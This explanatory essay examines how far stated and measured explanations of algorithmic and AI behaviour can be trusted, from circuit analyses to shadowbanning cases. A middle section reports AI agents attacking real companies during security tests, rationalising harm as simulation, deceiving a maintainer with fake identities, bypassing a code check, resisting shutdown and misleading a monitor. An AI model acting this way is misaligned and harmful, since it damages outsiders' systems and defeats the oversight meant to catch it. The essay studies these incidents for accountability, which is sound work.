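- how to measure success
- how strict a threshold to set
- how to word the prompts
- which random sample of prompts to use

Every option came from published software. Mahale fixed the plan and the decision rules in advance, and the plan covered 18,480 combinations of options. One of the scoring methods crashed on the software's own standard task, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 each produced a claim.

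A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers of the model contributed most to the behaviour and how many components were involved. There is a 73.2% chance that two analyses picked at random from the 7,561 gave different statements. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour depended mainly on early layers and was widely distributed. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that the same behaviour depended on a few components in late layers.

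No single rule would have fixed this. Even if all analysts had used the same measure of success, 59.4% of pairs would still have disagreed. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and looked only at which layers they named, the figure fell to 27.1%. This is a fairer measure of disagreement about where the behaviour happens, and it is still high for a document a regulator is supposed to rely on.

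Mahale also proposes a test of whether such evidence is fit to file. The company lists the choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a published source for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. It then runs every combination of these choices and reports the share that gives the most common statement. If the regulator allows a proportion *α* of the analyses to disagree, the evidence passes when that share is at least 1 − *α*. With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the analyses must agree, so GPT-2's 41.1% fails. The simplest statement meant for an affected person, which had only two possible versions, also falls short at 72.9%.

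The regulator can use this test without deciding which analyst is right. But the test is better at rejecting weak evidence than at certifying good evidence, because analyses can agree even when they are uninformative. All 2,067 of Mahale's circuits with 10,000 connections led to the same statement, and random selections of 10,000 connections also always agreed with one another, because a selection that large reaches every component. A company could therefore pass without learning anything about its model by listing only settings that produce very large circuits. The result also depends on how many versions of each choice the company includes.

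### How much the disagreement shows

The search for circuits does pick up something about the model, so Mahale's results don't mean that circuits are arbitrary. Among circuits of the same size, 27.5% of pairs led to different statements, compared with 42.3% for random selections of connections.

Bayat Makou and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that circuits which look different may perform the same computation. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using a task in which the model copies a word from earlier in the prompt. Circuits found with rare words differed from those found with common words, but the connections that differed also helped the model copy the other kinds of words. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99% of their performance. If this were also true of Mahale's circuits, analysts who named different layers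 might have picked different parts of one redundant mechanism.

Mahale replies that the circuits in the study were not interchangeable. Knowing whether one circuit got an example right barely helped predict whether another would. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.015. But the smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time, little better than guessing between the two names, and a third of all the claims came from circuits with 10 connections. Circuits that can't do the task will agree only by chance, whatever the model's real mechanism is. A competent analyst probably wouldn't file such a circuit, so the figure of 73.2% may overstate how often real filings would conflict.

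The study also covers only one task on one model from 2019. Mahale planned to repeat it on another small model but had not done so by August 2026.

Li and Subramani (2026) provide some evidence from larger models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which covers five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks. When they applied two standard search methods to the same model and task, the resulting circuits overlapped by only 23% on average. The circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%, and disabling another task's circuit did almost as much damage as disabling the task's own. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples.

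*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results from searches for the circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in GPT-2 and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Searches with three different random samples found circuits that overlapped by 80% to 100% and performed far better than random ones. This fits Mahale's finding that the choice of sample mattered least of the seven choices. An analyst who repeats a search and gets the same circuit has learned little about what another method would find. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that even small changes to the data often produced substantially different circuits.

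All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so this evidence does not show how often analysts would disagree about the larger models.

Shared standards might help. *CIRCUS* (2026) proposes running a search under many settings and counting a connection as part of the circuit's core only if it keeps appearing. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a guarantee that a circuit will stay stable when the examples change. Lan and colleagues want researchers to build common guidelines on a public platform, where they could also post failed replications and criticisms.

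A standard can produce agreement simply by making the choice for every analyst. If a regulator required the baseline (0,0), they would all tell the refused applicant that her income and her postcode contributed 5 points each, but not that a different address alone would have removed all 10.

A stronger standard would compare explanations with evidence from outside the method. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes five levels of evidence, the highest of which requires an explanation to lead to a new prediction that an experiment confirms. It gives the example of a heart disease study in which biologists reviewed gene interactions picked out by a model, mixed with random ones, without being told which were which. An examiner could test a lender's explanation in a similar way by submitting pairs of applications that differed only in the input cited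 in the explanation.

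## Reading an AI agent's stated reasons

A language model can also explain itself in words. Many current models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they answer or act, and anyone running the model can ask it questions afterwards. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task on a computer, it leaves a transcript of its inputs, reasoning, actions and results. In July 2026 Anthropic used such transcripts to explain why its models had broken into real companies' systems. Six weeks later it withdrew the explanation because it had relied on the models' own statements about what they believed.

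We usually accept what people say about their own thoughts. If a clerk at the lender says she thought an applicant's payslip was forged, her manager may disagree about the payslip but will normally accept that she thought so. Philosophers call this first-person authority. It is weaker when people explain what caused their behaviour. The clerk may sincerely say that she refused the applicant because of the payslip, although she has accepted similar payslips from people at better addresses. Her manager could find that out from the files without asking her.

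Unlike the clerk's explanation, a chain of thought can affect the decision it describes, because it comes before the action and the model uses it as input when choosing what to do next. This is an advantage, but anyone who relies on a chain of thought still has to assume that the model knows why it acts and reports this honestly.

A model may not have a single set of beliefs to report. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post that calls for more research into why AI models behave badly, raises the possibility that one part of a network drives an action while another represents disapproval of it. The post suggests treating a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations. Belief can be defined in the same way. If we say that an agent believed its target was simulated, we are then predicting that it would have acted differently towards a target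 it took to be real. An experimenter can test that prediction without deciding whether the model has a mind.

### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose the lender hands its decisions to an AI agent. The agent declines an applicant who earns 15,000 and lives in the postcode, and it cites her income in its chain of thought. To check whether income was really the reason, an investigator can start by reading the rest of the chain of thought. This is quick, but models don't always write down everything that influences them, so the agent may have used her address without mentioning it.

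The investigator can also question the model by cutting the transcript off just before the decision, inserting a question such as "Would you approve her at another address?", and collecting the replies. This can bring out things the agent had not written down, but the replies can depend on the wording. Anthropic found that "What's going on?" often got a different answer from "Are you connected to the real internet?" The investigator also has to assume that the model can tell what it would have done.

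Resampling means running the model again from a chosen point in the transcript. A model's output is partly random, so the same transcript can lead to different actions, and rerunning it many times shows how often the model takes each one. The investigator can also edit the transcript first to test whether a detail affects the decision. If the agent declines the applicant in 90 of 100 reruns with her real address and in 20 of 100 with a different one, the address strongly affected the decision, even if the agent gives other reasons in its chain of thought.

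The reasoning is the same as in a black-box audit with paired applications. It doesn't depend on the model's honesty, but the edited transcript has to be realistic. In a long task, the investigator also has to simulate the results of the agent's later actions, usually with another model. The agent starts each rerun with a record of everything it had already done, which may itself make it more likely to continue.

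The remaining evidence comes from activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. Anthropic used two tools to interpret them. One describes activations in a written paragraph, and the other measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word, such as "perhaps". Tools like these might show that the agent was processing the address while it wrote about income. However, the investigator has to assume that they translate activations correctly, and the written descriptions sometimes contain made-up details.

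Anthropic trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is odd, because the company had just misjudged an incident by reading a chain of thought. The strongest evidence for its revised account of the incident comes from resampling.

### Anthropic's account in July

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they try to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises.

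Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model used what it got from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. An internal research model broke into an outside company's system and stopped after recognising that the target was real.

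Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then argued that the system must be staged, partly because the clock showed a date in 2026. Anthropic concluded that the model believed the registry was part of the simulation. Anthropic thought that going to such lengths was not ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed. But it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, in which a model does not act as its developers intend.

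This was a reasonable first reading because Anthropic's instructions had misinformed the model, practice targets often imitate real systems, and the word "simulation" appeared repeatedly in the chain of thought.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) withdrew the company's earlier explanation of the incidents. The company said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It also found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. There, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up on an exercise, but the command to do so didn't work.

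### The experiments on Mythos 5

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. It showed each output the model had received during the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. In its chain of thought during the run, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of all actions. It described the outputs as simulated 72% of the time and otherwise did not address whether they were real.

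The model was therefore able to recognise most of this evidence. But the two percentages measure slightly different things, because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the original was working on its task and didn't have to comment. The copies also judged each output without the instruction that there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to expect a simulation.

Suppose such an instruction made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each output was twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. Seven independent outputs would multiply the odds of the real internet by 2⁷, or 128, which is enough to outweigh the instruction. But the outputs weren't independent, since a simulation good enough to include one convincing website could include others. Anyone can also keep the simulation theory by supposing a better simulation.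 After encountering several real internet domains, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

Anthropic also stopped the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. Within another 200 actions the figure had fallen to about 15%, and it was close to zero when the package went public, although signs of the real internet had accumulated. Late in the run the figure jumped to about 40%, just after the agent's software condensed the transcript into a summary. An earlier summary had coincided with a drop. A summary contains no new evidence about the internet, so the answers seem to have depended heavily on other content in the transcript.

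The model's answers also depended a little on the audience. When Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read, admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% of answers, although the target was equally real in both cases. Anthropic suggests that the model holds back its concerns when it communicates with people. Another possibility is that the promise of privacy itself prompts admissions, as a leading question can prompt the answer it seems to expect.

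When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it backtracked and insisted that everything was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or cut back its plans. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

These answers all show what the model would write, so Anthropic also tested what it would do. It went back to the moment before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and edited the preceding output to look more like the real internet, for example by adding genuine-looking certificate details. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Making the output look more fake didn't change that second share much either.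 At an earlier point, before the model had done anything harmful, signs of reality also had little effect on its actions.

If Mythos 5 had gone ahead only because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it go ahead less often. In one rerun it wrote that it might be looking at the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

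Anthropic then added a line stating that the target was a live machine on the public internet, not a replica. After reading it, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Whether the target was real or simulated did affect its behaviour, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

A reminder of which systems were in scope worked in a similar way. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, in 40% when the model had taken three more turns after it, and in none without a reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also contributed to the biased reading of evidence, since a model that continues mainly because it has already started may keep producing reasons to continue.

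The readings of activations gave weak support to the same conclusion. At 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the description of its activations indicated that the environment was real. Some descriptions of its follow-up answers mentioned building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that this could be an accurate summary of the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

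### Mistake, bias or deceit

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of inquiry model forensics. The post distinguishes misalignment, in which a model knowingly violates its user's intentions, from a mistake, in which it causes harm without realising. It lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. For example, some models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but it stopped when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths.

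The post recommends working out what each explanation predicts and testing those predictions. Its example is Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model that had to set up an automatic check on some code and save its work. The code already contained many errors, so the check blocked the model from saving. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors.

The model cheated less when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding work. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did. If it knew that the developer would object, it might have tried to hide what it had done. The researchers let it choose how thoroughly someone would review its work, and it was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating. They concluded that the model was lazy, and found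 no substantial evidence that it was misaligned in the stronger sense of knowing that the developer would disapprove. They added that they could easily be wrong, since a model that suspects a test may not hide what it has done.

The same approach helps with Mythos 5. The table compares three explanations of its conduct with the main findings.

| Finding | Honest mistake | Biased reasoning | Deceit |
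|---|---|---|---|
| It recognised signs of the real internet one at a time, but rarely during the run | Possible, given the false instruction | Expected | Expected |
| Signs of reality changed its words much more than its actions | Hard to explain | Expected | Possible, though it wrote its doubts down |
| It admitted possible harm more often in private | Hard to explain | Possible | Expected |
| It gave up its original route when told plainly that the target was real | Expected | Expected | Possible |
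| It made no attempt to hide its actions | Expected | Expected | Hard to explain |

An honest mistake fits the findings worst. Deceit is harder to rule out than the last two rows suggest, because a deceptive model might also stop once it had no excuse left. The forensics post warns that a capable misaligned model would tend to misbehave where it could plausibly deny intent. But each finding can be explained without deceit, and Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

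The model could have contradicted itself without misreporting its beliefs, although Anthropic argues that at least one of the contradictory answers could not have been an honest report. A person who says 5% and then 1% under questioning may have changed her mind, or may never have had a definite figure in mind. Contradictory answers are poor evidence of any stable belief. This undermines the July account, but it also means that nobody should treat the answers given in private as the model's real opinion.

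Recklessness is easier to establish, because it doesn't require knowing what the model believed. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a gun is loaded should not fire it at anyone. Mythos 5 had written that its plan would be unacceptable if it was on the real internet, but it never systematically tested whether it was. Even if all of its chain of thought was sincere, it took a serious risk with other people's systems.

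The agent's stated reasons also misled an automated monitor. Anthropic tested part of its offline monitoring system on the Mythos 5 incident. The system uses a model to look for dangerous conduct in transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the chain of thought led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, leaving only the user's messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

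### Stated reasons that passed a test

Claude Opus 4.7 gave a different account of its attack. Its chain of thought described the target as a real website with real users, and when Anthropic asked, 89% of its answers described the company as real. But 75% also claimed that it was authorised to access the system. It reasoned that the site must be part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name.

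If that was the agent's reason, more evidence that the company was real should have made no difference, while evidence that the agent lacked permission should have stopped it. Anthropic tested both. Adding a public record of a long-established business barely changed the rate of action against the site, from 69% to 67%. A notice on the site prohibiting access cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

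The reason Opus 4.7 gave therefore predicted its behaviour well, though it was a bad reason. The model questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked who exactly had authorised it and whether the authorisation covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that it had no permission.

The internal research model shows the risk of reading too much into a single transcript. In July, Anthropic was encouraged that its most recent model stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions depended on one another, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't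 know which is closer to the truth.

The words in this model's chain of thought had a large effect on what it did. When Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real, the model stopped in every rerun. It stopped in 14% of reruns with a neutral opening, and in none with a statement that everything was simulated. An investigator can learn something from text that affects the outcome this much, even if the inserted statements were blunter than what the model would have written.

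The research model also admitted to at least some bias in every follow-up answer on the subject. But Anthropic first described to the model how it had explained away inconvenient evidence, and then asked whether that was biased. A model that tends to agree with the person questioning it would have given the same answer.

### Two analyses of the UK incident

In a separate incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept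 its code, but the maintainer refused.

When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. That would be good evidence of a guilty mind in a person, but Mythos 5 had called the people it was dealing with "personas", so it may have thought it was fooling fictional characters as part of an exercise. In August the institute said it could not yet tell how much the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

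The institute and Anthropic both published analyses on 23 October. Järviniemi and colleagues, who did the institute's analysis, relied mainly on resampling combined with follow-up questions. They edited the summary that the agent, Mythos 5, used to track its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. After about four additions, the agent said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every rerun they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

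Anthropic's plain statement had worked better in the earlier incident, but Anthropic put it in the latest output, immediately before the model acted, while the institute put its warning in a summary of past work. Anthropic's test of reminders suggests that this difference in position matters.

The gap between a model's answers and its actions also depends on what researchers ask it. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

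Järviniemi and colleagues based their claim that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased on the arguments the model gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. They compiled 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In one, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too.

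Mythos 5 gave more of these invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable models from Anthropic, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", and Anthropic had reached much the same diagnosis of its own incidents in September. The researchers counted arguments in the models' answers to a direct question, and had done only a preliminary analysis of the chains of thought behind those answers.

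Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. This agrees with the institute's count, since GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". The transcript shows that the model sent a real person false messages under false names. It is less certain that this was dishonest in the full sense, because that may depend on whether the model believed the maintainer was a person, which the transcript alone can't show.

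XenoSpectrum reports that both analyses found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, but gave different explanations for why newer models had behaved better. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But the newer Anthropic models also showed much more awareness that they might be in an alignment test, so the institute would not confidently attribute the improvement to training.

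Anthropic's September account had reported that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation. Training can therefore produce this kind of improvement, but the result doesn't show how much of the difference in the institute's scenarios came from training.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, although the two groups shared and discussed their findings during the work. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if neither had seen the other's results.

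Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate Anthropic's own four incidents. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information with it. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a wider arrangement in October, under which METR's researchers can use Anthropic's internal systems much as Anthropic's staff do. The UK institute is giving METR its transcripts for a separate review.

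Neither analysis settled why Mythos 5 reasoned this way, and METR's access could help answer that question. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that the model's training had favoured completing tasks, but they had little information about it. Anthropic searched its own records and found mild biased reasoning in about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes. If training had rewarded this reasoning, the rate would be expected to rise over time, but it did not. Anthropic could not identify a single cause.

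## The accounts of users and affected people

The people a system affects usually have no code, transcripts or records to study, only their own experience and what others tell them. A photographer whose posts suddenly reach half their usual audience may suspect that the platform is hiding them, and a borrower who is refused a loan may suspect that her address counted against her. Users' suspicions have led to the discovery of faults that developers missed, but some widely shared theories have never had any support beyond the users' own stories.

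### From a bad week to a shared theory

Suppose the photographer's posts usually get about 1,000 views each, but for a week they get 500. She asks other photographers whether they have lost views too, and several say yes. She asks a friend who doesn't follow her to search for her name, and she posts similar pictures with and without a certain hashtag. Eventually the group agrees that the platform hides people who use the hashtag. Researchers call an informal explanation like this a folk theory.

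*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collected 15 cases in which people investigated a system they had come across in ordinary life. Typically, someone stumbles on a problem and tells others, and the group proposes and tests explanations. Sometimes the company then fixes the problem, but many of these efforts end before that.

Anyone who reasons this way assumes that their experience is due to the system rather than chance. Suppose a platform with a million accounts restricts 1,000 of them in one week, and each restricted account loses half its views. If 1% of the other accounts also lose half their views by chance, 9,990 more users see the same drop. Only about 9% of the users who saw the drop were restricted, although all of them are right that their views fell.

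The friend's search can greatly improve these odds. Suppose restricted accounts never appear in a stranger's search, and 1% of unrestricted accounts fail to appear because of some fault. Among people who had the bad week and can't be found, 1,000 are restricted and about 100 are not, so a photographer in this group who says she is restricted would be right about 91% of the time.

A user who suspects that a hashtag reduced her views can learn only so much by comparing notes with other users. If she asks who else has lost views, she will mostly hear from people who have. To find out whether the hashtag matters, she would also need to hear from people who used it and lost nothing, and from people who lost views without using it.

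The method also assumes that people in a given position notice things outsiders miss, and there is good evidence that they sometimes do. Shen and colleagues cite a team that spent many months removing racial and gender bias from software that captions images. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches, a mistake that people who worship there would see at once.

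### What counts as a shadowban

The term "shadowban" comes from web forums of about 2001, where moderators could hide a troublesome user's posts from everyone except that user. People now also use it when a platform's software quietly shows their posts to fewer people. According to EastMojo's *What is shadowbanning* (2022), platforms generally deny shadowbanning by referring to the older meaning. In 2018, for example, Twitter defined it as making someone's posts undiscoverable to everyone but their author, and said it didn't do this. By that definition, a platform could truthfully deny shadowbanning an account it had removed from search and from strangers' feeds, as long as followers could still see the posts.

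Platforms have been more open about the practice under other names. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, notes that YouTube and Facebook call it a policy on "borderline content". *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* reports that a Meta patent for hiding scam posts on Facebook Marketplace uses the words "shadow ban". A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's patents don't necessarily cover technology in its products.

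Instagram announced in 2019 that it would stop recommending some posts that did not break its rules. In 2020 its head, Adam Mosseri, said that shadowbanning "is not a thing". He explained that followers could still see a person's posts, and that nobody was guaranteed a place on the Explore page, where Instagram recommends posts to strangers. An influencer still could not tell from this whether Instagram was keeping her posts off that page.

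Kelley Cotter, who studies how people understand algorithms, interviewed 17 Instagram influencers about this dispute and collected posts, blogs and videos on it. In *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, she describes "black box gaslighting", in which a platform uses its standing as the expert on its own algorithms to make users doubt what they know and to weaken credible criticism.

A truthful correction can also make people doubt themselves, which is a difficulty for the concept. If the platform tells one of the 9,990 unlucky users that her bad week was chance, it is right, but she can't distinguish this from a false denial because she has only the company's word either way. Cotter's interviews are good evidence of how the denials affected influencers, who depend on being seen for their income. The interviews can't show how many of these influencers Instagram had restricted, or whether it meant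 to mislead them.

Some users who suspected a hidden restriction were right. In 2019 Instagram apologised to pole dancers after blocking several of their hashtags, which it said was a mistake. *Making sense of glitches* reports that Instagram has often blamed "technical glitches" when accounts disappear. A glitch and a deliberate restriction can look the same to users, who would need the platform's records to tell them apart.

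Researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology surveyed more than 1,000 American social media users, and nearly one in ten thought a platform had shadowbanned them. Tech Policy Press' *Shadowbanning* adds that these users were disproportionately male, conservative, Latino or non-cisgender. Those groups may face more restrictions or may be quicker to suspect them, and a survey of beliefs can't distinguish between these explanations.

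Instagram's Account Status tool now tells people whether their posts are eligible for recommendation, which could in principle replace much of the guesswork. *'Sexy jail' and performative transparency* (Are, 2026) surveyed 100 people who post pole dancing content and concluded that the tool was a box-ticking exercise. Pole dancers have had more trouble with Instagram than most users, so the tool faces a harder test with them, and their experience is weak evidence of how well it works for users in general.

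### Mekić v. X

Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher with more than 20,000 followers on X (formerly Twitter), got a court to examine X's restriction of his account. On 11 October 2023 he shared a news report about criticism of a European plan to scan private messages for child abuse material. X's detection software flagged the post, which contained the Dutch word for child pornography, and X restricted his whole account without telling him. He found out when other users told him they couldn't find him. X reviewed the restriction, decided it was unjustified and lifted it on 16 October, again without telling him.

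When Mekić complained, he got an automated reply. X sent a general description of its policy in November, but he said he never received it. X's lawyers confirmed the restriction only in January 2024. By then he had gone to court without a lawyer, using a European procedure for small claims.

X admitted to the Court of Amsterdam (2024) that it had left Mekić's posts out of search results and out of the timelines of people who didn't follow him, but argued that he could still use the main functions of the service. The judge found that X had breached its contract and could not rely on terms that let it withdraw paid features at any time for any reason. The court awarded Mekić $1.87, the share of his subscription fee for the days of the restriction, and ordered X to give him an effective way to contact it.

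Mekić had also asked for a declaration that X acted unlawfully. The judge agreed that X had broken Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to give users reasons for reducing their visibility, but refused the declaration because Mekić now knew the reasons. X said that this procedure allowed no appeal. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, says that to his knowledge this was the first judgment on shadowbanning under the Act. By Twitter's 2018 definition, Mekić had not been shadowbanned, because his followers could still see his posts.

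Mekić was right about what had happened, but the reason would have been hard to guess. The restriction began two days before a newspaper published his article accusing the European Commission of misleading citizens. He learned of the restriction on 13 October, the day the article came out. Leiden University (2025) describes the article first and the disappearance shortly afterwards, so a reader might easily conclude that one caused the other.

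The court accepted X's explanation, and nobody in the case had examined the detection software. Mekić sought more evidence in a separate case about his personal data. On 4 July 2024 the Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the same district court, found X's answers too vague for him to check how it had used his data. Pinsent Masons reports that the court ordered X to disclose any "reputation scores", its labels for his account, and notes from Guano, its log of moderation actions, and set a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay.

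X handed over the notes with large parts blacked out as trade secrets, and appealed. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the appeal judges read the full notes and rejected most of X's objections, because X could not explain what concrete harm disclosure would do. They allowed it to withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, which could help people who run bots. The ruling came on 14 April 2026, after Mekić had spent two and a half years challenging a restriction that lasted five days. It took effect immediately, as the Dutch state secretary for justice told parliament (van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*).

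He was also lucky in the kind of restriction he faced. As Leerssen points out, anyone can show that an account is missing from search by searching for it. The photographer with half her usual views would have to prove that the platform had moved her posts further down other people's feeds, which is much harder.

### What survived of the cropping complaint

Twitter used to crop large photographs in previews with a model that predicted which part people would look at. Users tested the model together in public, and the company later ran its own study. In September 2020 Colin Madland, who is white, posted a screenshot of a video call with a Black colleague, and the preview showed only Madland. He swapped the two sides of the picture, and the preview still showed only him.

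Thousands of people joined in. One user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that the cause was the color of their ties, red for McConnell and blue for Obama, so the user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs.

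These experiments were sensible, and they ruled out position and tie colour as explanations for the McConnell result. But further tests with the same two photographs would reveal little about how the model treated other people. Users were also more likely to share striking results. Suppose the model had no racial preference, and 1,000 people each tested five different pairs of faces, each with one lighter and one darker face. About 31 people would see the model select the lighter face all five times by chance. If only those 31 posted their results, the evidence of racial bias would look overwhelming.

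Twitter said it had tested the model for bias before using it. In 2021 three of its researchers, Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra, published a larger study, *Image Cropping on Twitter*. They made thousands of images, each joining randomly chosen photographs of two celebrities, one from each of two groups, and recorded which person the model picked. A model with no preference would pick each group half the time.

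| Groups compared | Group the model favoured | Difference from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 8% |
| Black and white people | White people | 4% |
| Black and white women | White women | 7% |
| Black and white men | White men | 2% |

The users were right in their main complaint that the model favored white people, but the preference was much weaker than the most popular examples suggested. If the model picks the white person in about 54 of every 100 pairs, a tester needs roughly 600 random pairs for a margin of error of 4 percentage points. A user with a handful of photographs could not have established a preference that small.

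Another complaint, from January 2019, concerned a preview of a picture of two men and two women that cut off the women's heads and centred on their chests. Twitter's researchers looked for a general pattern of this kind and didn't find one. The model missed the head in about 3 of every 100 pictures of either sex, usually centring instead on something like the number on a sports shirt.

Twitter was examining its own model, and the celebrity portraits it used may not resemble the pictures people normally post. But the company published its code and later offered prizes to outsiders who found other biases. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered artificial faces and found that the model tended to give higher scores to slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned versions. Because he compared versions of the same face, his result is better evidence of what the model responded to than a comparison of different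 celebrities.

In May 2021 Twitter largely stopped cropping photographs automatically in its mobile apps. Its researchers had argued that users, rather than a machine, should choose how people appear, even if automatic cropping favored no group.

### Credibility and concepts

The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), described two ways of wronging people as knowers, which may help explain why companies so often dismiss what users tell them. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice makes a listener give someone's word less credit than it deserves. Her main example is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a jury disbelieves because he is Black. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because society lacks the concept and people like them have had little say in shaping its concepts. Before the term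 "sexual harassment" existed, women who suffered it at work struggled to say what was wrong.

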